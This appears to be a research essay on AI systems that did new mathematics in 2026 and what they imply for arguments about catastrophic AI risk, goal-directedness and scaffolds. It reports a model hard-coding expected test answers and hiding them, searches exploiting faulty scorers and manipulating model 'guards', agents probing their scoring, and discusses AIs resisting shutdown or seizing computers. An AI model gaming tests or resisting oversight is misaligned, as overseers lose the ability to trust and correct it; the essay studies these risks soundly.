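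It isn't clear how much the training contributes to the results. TTT-Discover used an open model and set new records on almost every problem its developers attempted. It also did significantly better than another system, ThetaEvolve, with the same model and computing budget. But Beck and colleagues had less success with another form of training. They made 64 slightly altered copies of a model, scored the programs each copy wrote, and shifted the model's parameters towards the copies that did well. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Using the altered copies without shifting the parameters gave better results, and sampling from the original model was better still.

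Training can have this effect because a search needs only one excellent program. Suppose one model's programs always score 2.60, while another's usually score 2.0 but reach 2.636 once in 1,000 attempts. The first model has a much better average, but after 5,000 attempts the second is more than 99% likely to have found the better packing.

TTT-Discover gives extra weight to the best results, which should help with this problem. Beck and colleagues tried a similar weighting, but not TTT-Discover's full method. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 and Hill Sampling, which does no training, reached 0.380882. TTT-Discover used a model with six times as many parameters, so this small difference may not come from the training.

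### Ten thousand agents and one problem

In September 2026, a team of AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Credit is in dispute because the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using AI to work on closely related problems.

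According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), people made these decisions:

- They chose the problems. These were all the open Millennium problems, a few other important ones and some easier ones, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.
- They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Versions A and B ask for a proof that flows stay smooth, and versions C and D for a proof that they can break down.
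- They gave the agents tools for running code and reading a saved copy of the internet, and allowed them to send messages only within their own group.
- Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. People then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group for new prompts.
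- They switched the agents to a newer version of the model when it became available.

Within those limits, the agents produced the intermediate results that Codex collected, exchanged messages about the problem and put together the final argument. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents divided the work or settled disagreements.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and received the pooled insights from other groups. It had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, that would be 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, but the real distribution was probably very uneven.

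Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million of that.

The decisions people made look a lot like an outer loop. The separate groups resemble the islands in AlphaEvolve's database, and pooling their insights resembles letting programs move between islands. When the Euler problem was solved, people put more effort into the most promising line of work. But AlphaEvolve's loop makes such choices thousands of times by comparing scores, whereas OpenAI's researchers made a few by judging which work was likely to produce results.

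The researchers also had a goal that wasn't assigned to any group. They wanted to settle whether flows stay smooth or can break down, whichever the answer was, while one group's task was to prove that they stay smooth and another's was to prove that they can break down. A firm does something similar when it funds two rival designs for a product. The whole-system view fits this well, as long as the system includes the researchers.

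The hint about Nikodym sets showed AlphaEvolve how good a construction could be, and the Euler solution may have helped in the same way. The Euler solution showed the agents that solutions to a closely related equation can break down, and gave them a complete argument to learn from.

The agents also had human work to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one flow that breaks down. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was irregular, so their result didn't meet the conditions of the prize problem. The remaining step, keeping the combined force smooth, is extremely hard, but agents that start there need less foresight than agents that have to invent the whole strategy.

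### Progress without a score

The biggest difference from AlphaEvolve is that OpenAI describes no graded score for unfinished proofs. A packing that scores 1.10 is measurably better than one that scores 1.0, but nobody has a formula for how close an incomplete argument about Navier–Stokes is to a proof. Lean can check a proof once someone has written it out in full, which here happened only after the agents had found the argument.

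| Search | What chooses the next step | What judges progress | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A fixed rule | The scorer | No |
| EvoX | A rule that the model can rewrite | The scorer | No |
| Kakeya tool chain | Mathematicians, between tools | The scorer, then people and a proof checker | No |
| Agentic variation operators | A coding agent | The scorer | No |
| TTT-Discover | A fixed rule | The scorer | Yes, through training on the score |
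| Navier–Stokes | Agents within groups, people between them | Agents and people, then Lean | Yes, people switched to a newer version |

Without a graded score, the search has much less information for choosing which attempts to build on. Keeping each good idea as it appears still takes far fewer attempts than waiting for one attempt to contain them all, but something has to recognize the good ideas before the proof is finished.

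To prove this theorem, an agent has to estimate where an idea leads as well as check that it's correct, because most true statements about fluids don't help with the proof. Choosing a step based on that estimate is planning, so the result is better evidence of planning than AlphaEvolve's records are.

The evidence is still indirect. People and Codex did some of the recognizing when they pooled insights across groups. Agents may also have tried the steps of a known strategy one after another, with little idea of which would work. OpenAI has published the proof and the totals, but its account of the run doesn't include the messages, which would be the best place to look for predictions that agents made and later acted on.

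Such messages could reveal how agents correct their plans, as in a log from another project, in which Anthropic describes Claude agents proving theorems on a shared platform. In one entry, an agent pointed out a mistake in another agent's planned route through a proof about modular functions. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and dropped the route, noting that the statement might still be true. The agents made this correction without prompting from a person or a scorer.

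If the Navier–Stokes agents did the same, their team would meet the condition of repairing its own failures much more fully than AlphaEvolve does. The team also kept working when people replaced the model, as a firm does when its directors change. The goal was in the problem statement, and presumably in many of the messages. Together these points favour the whole-system view. The version of the scaffold view that puts the goal in a scorer fits less well, because nothing acts as a scorer until Lean checks the finished proof.

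A defender of the model view could answer that the team mattered less than the model. OpenAI says the internal model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and simple methods often do nearly as well as elaborate ones when the model is good enough. To test this, OpenAI would have to give the same number of tokens to agents that can't communicate. It reports no such comparison, and one is unlikely to appear soon because each run costs several million dollars.

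### Results from smaller teams

In another OpenAI result, from May 2026, a general-purpose model, rather than a system built to search for mathematics, disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*.

An AlphaEvolve scorer could count the pairs in any particular set of points. But the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so no single count could disprove it. Finite scores had already proved misleading when AlphaEvolve's constructions seemed to beat a known exponent only because the sets were small. The model needed a general argument, which no score on a finite set could verify.

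This case favours the model view more than any of the others. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who observed that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. But the proof doesn't show how the model chose its steps or how many attempts failed. One success among thousands of separate attempts would be weaker evidence of a plan than success on the first attempt.

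#### A result that nobody asked for

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who isn't a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that determine the pattern of the primes lie on one line. Claude, working as a small team of agents, didn't prove it. Instead, in August 2026, the team showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% previously established.

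Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself:

- Two developed the main mathematical ideas.
- Thirteen contributed ideas to those two.
- Thirty tried to find new ideas and failed.
- Thirteen checked the arguments.
- Two helped to write the first version of the paper.

The whole effort used 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 as many as the Navier–Stokes work. The agents reviewed each other's proofs, searched for counterexamples and downloaded 54 papers to make sure the result was new.

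This result is hard to explain on the scaffold view, because nobody had written down the improved bound as a goal. An outer loop that only checked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have discarded the bound as a failure. The agents recognized that it was worth keeping, using standards that must have come from the model's training.

But a person supplied some of the persistence. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get past its initial doubts. The messages contained no mathematics, so a very simple outer loop, such as a short program that sends "keep going" every hour, could have done the same job. This time, the capable part of the system would be a team of agents rather than a single model call.

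#### The Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge released no conventional paper. The best evidence of how he and Claude worked is his short statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

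By this account, Alpöge set the strategy, having the idea of combining two very different methods that worked in a simpler setting and guiding the search to a similar situation for the real problem. Alpöge says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made tens of surprising contributions. The one example given concerns the proof's long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the whole numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000 lifts.

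Anthropic found that in ordinary programming work, users of its coding agent make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Alpöge's early role fits that pattern. The length of the chain seems closer to a planning decision because the rest of the argument depends on it, so Claude was probably doing some of the planning by the end.

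Quanta Magazine also concludes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. That makes it the best evidence for a version of the whole-system view in which the system includes a mathematician. Claude contributed more than the details, and Alpöge did more than choose a problem and wait, which is often all a user of AlphaEvolve has to do.

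However, almost all of this depends on one participant's recollection. According to Quanta Magazine, the outline in Alpöge's statement doesn't make sense to experts in the field, and one wrote that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. The code proves the theorem, but it doesn't record the rejected ideas, who proposed each step, or whether Claude had a reason to expect √*X* to work before trying it.

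## What the answer changes in arguments about catastrophic risk

An influential case for expecting catastrophe from very capable AI rests on three premises:

- Solving very hard problems requires consequentialist planning.
- A system that plans this way has goals that reach beyond the task people gave it.
- Goals like that make a very capable system dangerous, because people can get in the way of almost any goal.

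AlphaEvolve finds new mathematics, though for most of a run no part of it clearly plans. It appears to be a counterexample to the first premise, but whether it is one depends on what "planning" means, and the premise's defenders don't all use the word in the same way.

### Why hard problems might require goals

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares claims that an AI's ability to finish long projects and its tendency to behave as if it wants things are "more-or-less the same fact". Long projects keep running into surprises. A system that switched targets at each surprise would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", because it concerns only what a system does. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start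 to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of goal-directedness. Stockfish never holds back out of fairness or mercy, and it changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks the current one. MIRI thinks this kind of goal-directedness is close to necessary for superintelligence, but not sufficient.

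The AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen makes a stronger claim, about what happens inside the system. Gillen argues that a useful superhuman AI must have some model of why actions lead to particular outcomes, and must choose its actions because of those outcomes, since otherwise it couldn't deal with obstacles it had never met. Gillen used to think a language model with a little extra training could do superhuman work and stay harmless, but came to see this as a mistake because it assumed that a fact about existing models would still hold for models able to do research. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, a report Gillen co-wrote, is about novel science on the scale of projects that would take many people several years.

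The second premise has less support. Soares argues that training an AI towards one target can leave it pursuing other things that merely correlated with that target during training, but admits offering "even less argument" for this than for the first claim. The main illustration is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control.

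For the third premise, MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. To this AI, a person in the way is an obstacle just as a wall is, and so is anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a superintelligent AI would prefer plans that are more likely to work, so it would tend to favour fast plans and plans in which nobody else makes important decisions.

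The premise that the system will take power from everyone else needs an argument that nothing else the system cares about, and nothing in its circumstances, would stop it. Showing that power would help the system achieve its goals is not enough, since money would help with most people's goals and most people still don't rob banks.

### Whether AlphaEvolve is a counterexample

By Soares's definition, AlphaEvolve wants something, because it reaches the same kind of outcome from many starting points. It usually matches or beats the best known result even when it starts from a poor construction. So AlphaEvolve is, if anything, a minor example of Soares's claim rather than an exception to it.

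AlphaEvolve is a much better counterexample to Gillen's version. The outer loop contains no model of why an edit raises the score. The language model sometimes works out a construction before writing it, but it retains nothing from a call once the call ends. Records of similar systems show little foresight over a whole run.

*The Road to Wanting*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes cases between these two versions. A thermostat is near the bottom of their scale. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever. A wasp is a little higher. It drags a cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this 40 times. A wasp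 from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds.

Evolutionary coding systems can behave much like the first wasp. Pelleriti and colleagues found that searches kept restoring deleted code. Yet such systems have set mathematical records, because a search doesn't need to learn much from its failures if a reliable checker can test every attempt with little computation.

The overall argument requires "wanting" to mean the same thing in every premise, which is a problem under either sense of the word. In the weak, behavioural sense, AlphaEvolve fits the first premise, but the second doesn't follow, because AlphaEvolve stops pursuing a high score when the run ends. In Gillen's stronger sense, it is easier to believe that a planner's goals would extend beyond its task, but AlphaEvolve solves some open problems without being such a planner.

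The researcher Steven Byrnes has a version that avoids this difficulty. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) argues that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating skilled humans or through consequentialism, which Byrnes describes as having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. AlphaEvolve combines something like both, because its language model learned from human writing and its outer loop keeps whatever scores well.

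Byrnes expects systems that search for the best outcome to be ruthless unless programmers deliberately prevent it, but doesn't object to this in systems that play chess or design chips. AlphaEvolve fits that description well. It readily exploits a faulty scorer, and in most of mathematics the worst result is a week of wasted work.

### How far the counterexample reaches

Georgiev and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's main purpose is to construct objects with good numerical properties, and that it isn't a general-purpose solver. Mathematicians usually want both an upper and a lower bound on a quantity, and often AlphaEvolve can help with only one of them. It could find the five-circle packing that scores 1.1036, for instance, but no number of runs would prove that a better packing doesn't exist. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that mathematicians might one day label some conjectures "AlphaEvolve-hard"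 because they are difficult for this method.

Someone who believes the first premise can reply that AlphaEvolve's problems aren't hard in the relevant way. This reply has some merit, because Soares's argument is about a world that keeps interfering with plans, and a square doesn't change while AlphaEvolve packs circles into it. One could accept the argument for running a company and still doubt that it applies to designing an object, even a very complicated one.

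Some tasks that look long also turn out to be a series of short ones. Soares gives the example of writing a long series of books with foreshadowing. But a writer can decide on the ending first, note it down, and then add hints to the earlier chapters one at a time.

The reply raises a problem, though. The argument has the same form whether the task is winning at chess, proving a theorem, curing cancer or conquering the galaxy, and it clearly fails for chess. If it works for conquering the galaxy, some feature of that task must explain why, and calling the task "hard" doesn't identify that feature. The Riemann hypothesis used to be a reasonable example of a problem that might be hard enough. Levent Alpöge and Claude have now proved it without a catastrophe, although Alpöge set much of the strategy.

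The results that AI systems achieved without a graded score give the first premise some support. Without a scorer, it seems something else has to predict where an idea will lead. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had to plan, in that they had to judge unfinished ideas by where they might lead.

These results provide much less evidence about the second premise. OpenAI's account gives no sign that the Navier–Stokes agents pursued anything beyond the theorem, though it doesn't include the agents' messages. Staff of METR and Redwood Research investigated a different group of OpenAI agents, whose main goal seemed to be finding out how they were being scored. That is closer to a goal beyond the task.

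Claude had the skill to improve the bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but a person who wasn't a mathematician had to keep telling it to continue. If the ability to do long projects and the tendency to stick with them were the same thing, we would expect Claude to have needed less encouragement. This is only one case, and developers could probably train a model to persist without being told.

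Byrnes proposes a much harder test than proving any single theorem. The test is to seal millions of language models in a box with a simulated world and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. People in the box would have developed new sciences and industries, but Byrnes thinks language models would not, at least not today's kind. Some process in the box has to select which new ideas to keep, and if it keeps whatever seems right, errors will accumulate. Byrnes argues that this selection has to be based on consequences, and that over the centuries it would replace whatever the models had learned by imitating people.

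AlphaEvolve already has a mechanism of this kind, but people write a new scorer for every problem. A proof checker such as Lean could stop false theorems from accumulating in the box, but it couldn't identify which of the endless true ones were worth proving.

A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that humans would make progress in the box without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts as well as goals. If models can imitate those instincts, perhaps they could select ideas in the same way. Byrnes replied that models are good at imitating a person at one moment but bad at imitating how that person changes while learning something new. The Riemann proof, which came nine months later, makes the limits of imitation look less certain, but it is far from a test of the box.

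### A fixed goal in the outermost loop

Another part of the risk argument concerns a system's structure. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist describes a picture that many writers on AI risk take for granted. The AI has an outermost loop with one goal that never changes, and this loop decides how to use all of the AI's other abilities. nostalgebraist calls such a system a "wrapper-mind" and asks why a capable AI should be one. People don't seem to be wrapper-minds, since their deepest goals change over their lives, and they are still capable. The wrapper's purpose is also unclear, because all the intelligence in this picture is inside it.

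Thane Ruthenis defends the idea in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022). The argument is about training, which repeatedly adjusts an AI so that it does better on some measure, *R*:

- In a simple environment, the AI doesn't need to represent *R*. A calculator gives correct answers without caring about arithmetic.
- In a somewhat richer environment, a collection of habits can do well enough, because together they approximate *R*.
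- If the environments are varied enough, every collection of habits will sooner or later meet one where it leads away from *R*. Only an AI that aims at *R* itself will keep doing well.
- Some environments offer so few resources that any effort spent on other goals leads to failure. Training therefore removes the other goals.

Ruthenis expects training only to push an AI toward being a perfect wrapper-mind, and accepts that the AI might end up aiming at something that merely resembles *R*.

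In an exchange below the essay, a critic points out that an AI with a different goal could do just as well in training by behaving as if it cared about *R*, so training couldn't distinguish the two. The critic also worries that the argument is circular, because any AI that fails to become a wrapper-mind can be dismissed as having had too little variety in its training. Ruthenis answers with a more concrete condition: if there are too many situations to memorize habits for, the AI needs a way to generate new ones as it goes, and training will point this generator towards *R*. The critic replies that an AI could use such a generator when it needed one, as a person might sit down to think, without the generator controlling the AI.

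AlphaEvolve can't settle this dispute, because people wrote its outermost loop and training did not shape it. TTT-Discover does train a model on something like *R*, but on only one problem, which is about as little variety as a training environment can have. Even by Ruthenis's argument, then, we should expect the model to learn habits rather than a general desire for high scores.

AlphaEvolve is more informative about whether a wrapper would be dangerous. Ruthenis's wrapper-mind pursues one thing at the expense of everything else in the universe. AlphaEvolve's loop has that property in full, since only the score affects which programs it favours. The loop is harmless, so a fixed outermost goal isn't enough to make a system dangerous.

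A comment on *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment* warns against reading too much into harmless systems like AlphaEvolve. The computer-controlled enemies in shooting games are harmless too, and we can't infer from that whether a much more general AI would be. This is fair, but we can still learn from AlphaEvolve which ingredients of catastrophic risk it lacks.

### What else the danger needs

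#### Scope of action

AlphaEvolve's programs run in a sandbox, so when one exploits a flaw, the damage is usually limited to a wrong number. In the puzzle with three guards, the program could send messages to the language models playing the guards, and the search found a way to manipulate them. The search was optimizing no harder than usual, but its programs had access to models that could be manipulated. If the guards had been people, the same search would have favoured whatever messages worked on people.

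#### Knowledge of the world

To resist being switched off, a system has to represent that someone might switch it off and that this would lower the final score. AlphaEvolve's loop represents neither. Its language model encodes information about computers and off switches, but it has almost no way to carry a plan from one call to the next. Coding agents that run for a week with their own memory have much more opportunity to use such information.

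#### An open-ended goal

The goal of packing five circles may seem safely limited, because no packing is known to score more than 1.1036. But a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited effort. Suppose a planner has a 99% chance of ending with the best packing, and otherwise ends with the one that scores 1.0877. Taking over some extra computers would raise this chance to 99.9%. The expected gain is

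0.009 × (1.1036 − 1.0877) ≈ 0.00014.

A planner that only maximized its expected score would take any computers that would raise it, whoever owned them. AlphaEvolve can't do this, because its loop can't estimate the gain from more computers and has no way to get them. The limits on its number of programs and the length of a run are set outside its goal, and they probably do more for safety than the score having a maximum.

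A reviewer of Soares's essay lists other reasons why a system that pursues distant outcomes might not be dangerous. It could also want to be honest and helpful, and put that first when its goals conflict. Its goals might never make turning on its overseers attractive. Or people could keep making the decisions themselves. AlphaEvolve relies entirely on this last safeguard, which is easy to maintain when the system only produces programs.

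#### Danger without an agent

Even that may not be enough if people act on what the search finds. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a participant called John argues that the danger comes from the difficulty of specifying a search that finds plans powerful enough to matter but excludes those that would kill everyone, rather than from the AI that acts, where people look for it. This difficulty applies equally to an AI that only answers questions.

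The transaction scheduler is a small, harmless example of this problem. The search didn't act on anything, but a company that trusted the score and installed the winning program would have left 99% of its transactions unscheduled. Somebody would notice that within minutes. A plan for an economy could fail more slowly, and it might be too late to choose a different one by the time anyone noticed.

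AlphaEvolve has a good safety record in large part because it works on mathematics, where people can often check a result completely. The same loop would deserve much more suspicion if its scorer rated political strategies.

### Inspecting the scaffold and testing the model

The goal's location also affects what people should check. If the goal is in the scaffold, they can read it, which was much of the appeal of Drexler's AI services.

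People can read a scorer without understanding its consequences. In the triangle problem, the mathematicians didn't notice the flaw in their scorer until AlphaEvolve exploited it.

If the goal is in the model, any system that uses the model will have the goal too. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, their reply to the hope that AI will remain a tool. Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Users reported that it also hid these answers in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this. A company could put such a model into a carefully designed scaffold and still get a system that cheats.

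#### Questionnaires and agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) explain in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* why the results of testing a model once may not apply to every scaffold. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. The answer is useful only if it predicts what the same model does as an agent with tools and memory.

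One example is a test in which a model reads that it will be replaced tomorrow by a version with more safety training and that it has a chance to copy itself secretly. It then has to say whether it will. An agent at a real company would have to piece this situation together from an email about a software update, a chat about lunch and a folder of deployment instructions. Nobody would point out the moral choice or offer a yes or a no. The agent would act through a long series of small steps, most of which would look innocent.

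Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also collect evidence that scaffolds change behaviour. In one experiment, a simple scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. In others, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that safety training has the same weakness, since much of it compares two short answers to a short prompt. Training a model inside a realistic scaffold would help, but other companies will put the same model into scaffolds its developer has never seen.

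They describe this evidence as preliminary, and some of it concerns abilities rather than values. A model that solves more puzzles with a scaffold hasn't necessarily become less safe. Still, the burden of proof seems to be on anyone who treats a questionnaire as a prediction.

#### The same questions in different scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured part of this effect. It tested six leading models on questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

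Two of the scaffolds, one that has the model alternate between reasoning and acting and one that uses several agents, made little difference on average. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate calls and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

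The cause was that map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it broke up a multiple-choice question, so the separate calls treated it as an open question. Gringras found that switching between these two formats could change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, partly because the formats need different scoring methods.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 do worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 do better by 18.8, which averages to a one-point improvement. So a developer can't tell whether map-reduce makes a system more sycophantic from the scaffold alone or the model alone.

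Two of this study's scaffolds had little effect, but that doesn't refute Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, because the models were still answering test questions rather than working for a week with access to a company's email. Claude Opus 4.6 was also both the main model used to build the testing software and one of the six models tested, an awkward overlap that Gringras discusses openly.

Scaffolds can also improve safety. Gringras cites work by Rosser and Foerster, who used an evolutionary search, much like AlphaEvolve's outer loop, to find safer scaffolds for groups of agents and reported a 79.4% improvement in safety. One would want to check whether the winning scaffolds exploited the scorer.

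For AlphaEvolve itself, it makes sense to test the whole system with the scorer it will use. A model's good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence about the edits it will propose after 5,000 rounds of low scores. Even if the whole loop has run without problems on circle packing, it may behave differently when its programs can send messages to other people's software.

### A scientific AI without goals

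If the danger comes from goals, one response is to build an AI that does science without having any. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One of its two parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions.

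Both parts have to keep track of uncertainty. If *D* is the data and *T* stands for a theory, the probability of an answer *A* to a question *Q* is

P(*A* | *Q*, *D*) = Σ P(*T* | *D*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *T*),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the question is whether some action would cause serious harm. A theory with a 90% chance of being right puts the risk at 0.1%, and a rival theory with a 10% chance puts it at 20%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would report a risk 20 times lower. Bengio and colleagues would use these estimates to help human researchers, and also as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems from taking risky actions.

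AlphaEvolve gives some support to the Scientist AI proposal because it shows that people can get new results from a system with very little agency. But AlphaEvolve selects whatever scores well, while a Scientist AI should give the same answer whether or not anyone likes the result.

An older objection to such proposals comes from Gwern Branwen, who argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outperform systems that only give advice, because an agent can choose its own experiments and decide what to think about next. He also argued that customers will prefer to pay for a system that does the job over one that explains how to do it. The AI results in mathematics during 2026 fit this forecast uncomfortably well. AlphaEvolve tightly constrained its model, whereas the most famous results came from agents with tools, memory and a good deal of freedom.

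Another objection is that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Veedrac's story about paperclips makes the same point, that a short script can supply the persistence a model lacks. Bengio's proposal would then depend on who controls the script. John's worry about searching for powerful plans also applies, because "which plan would work?" is a request for a search even when the system answering it has no goals.

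Training also might not produce the system that Bengio and colleagues describe. Soares's point about evolution applies to any target, including accurate probabilities. A model trained to estimate them might learn to do that, or it might learn something else that gives the same answers on every question its developers can check.

The guardrail is probably the easiest part to try on a system like AlphaEvolve. Before anyone used a winning program, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that it does the task, and it should easily spot a scheduler that ignores 297 out of 300 transactions. If this estimate became part of the score, the outer loop would select programs that the guardrail overrates, much as it selected messages that fooled the guards. It would be safer to run the check once, after the search, and keep the result out of the database.
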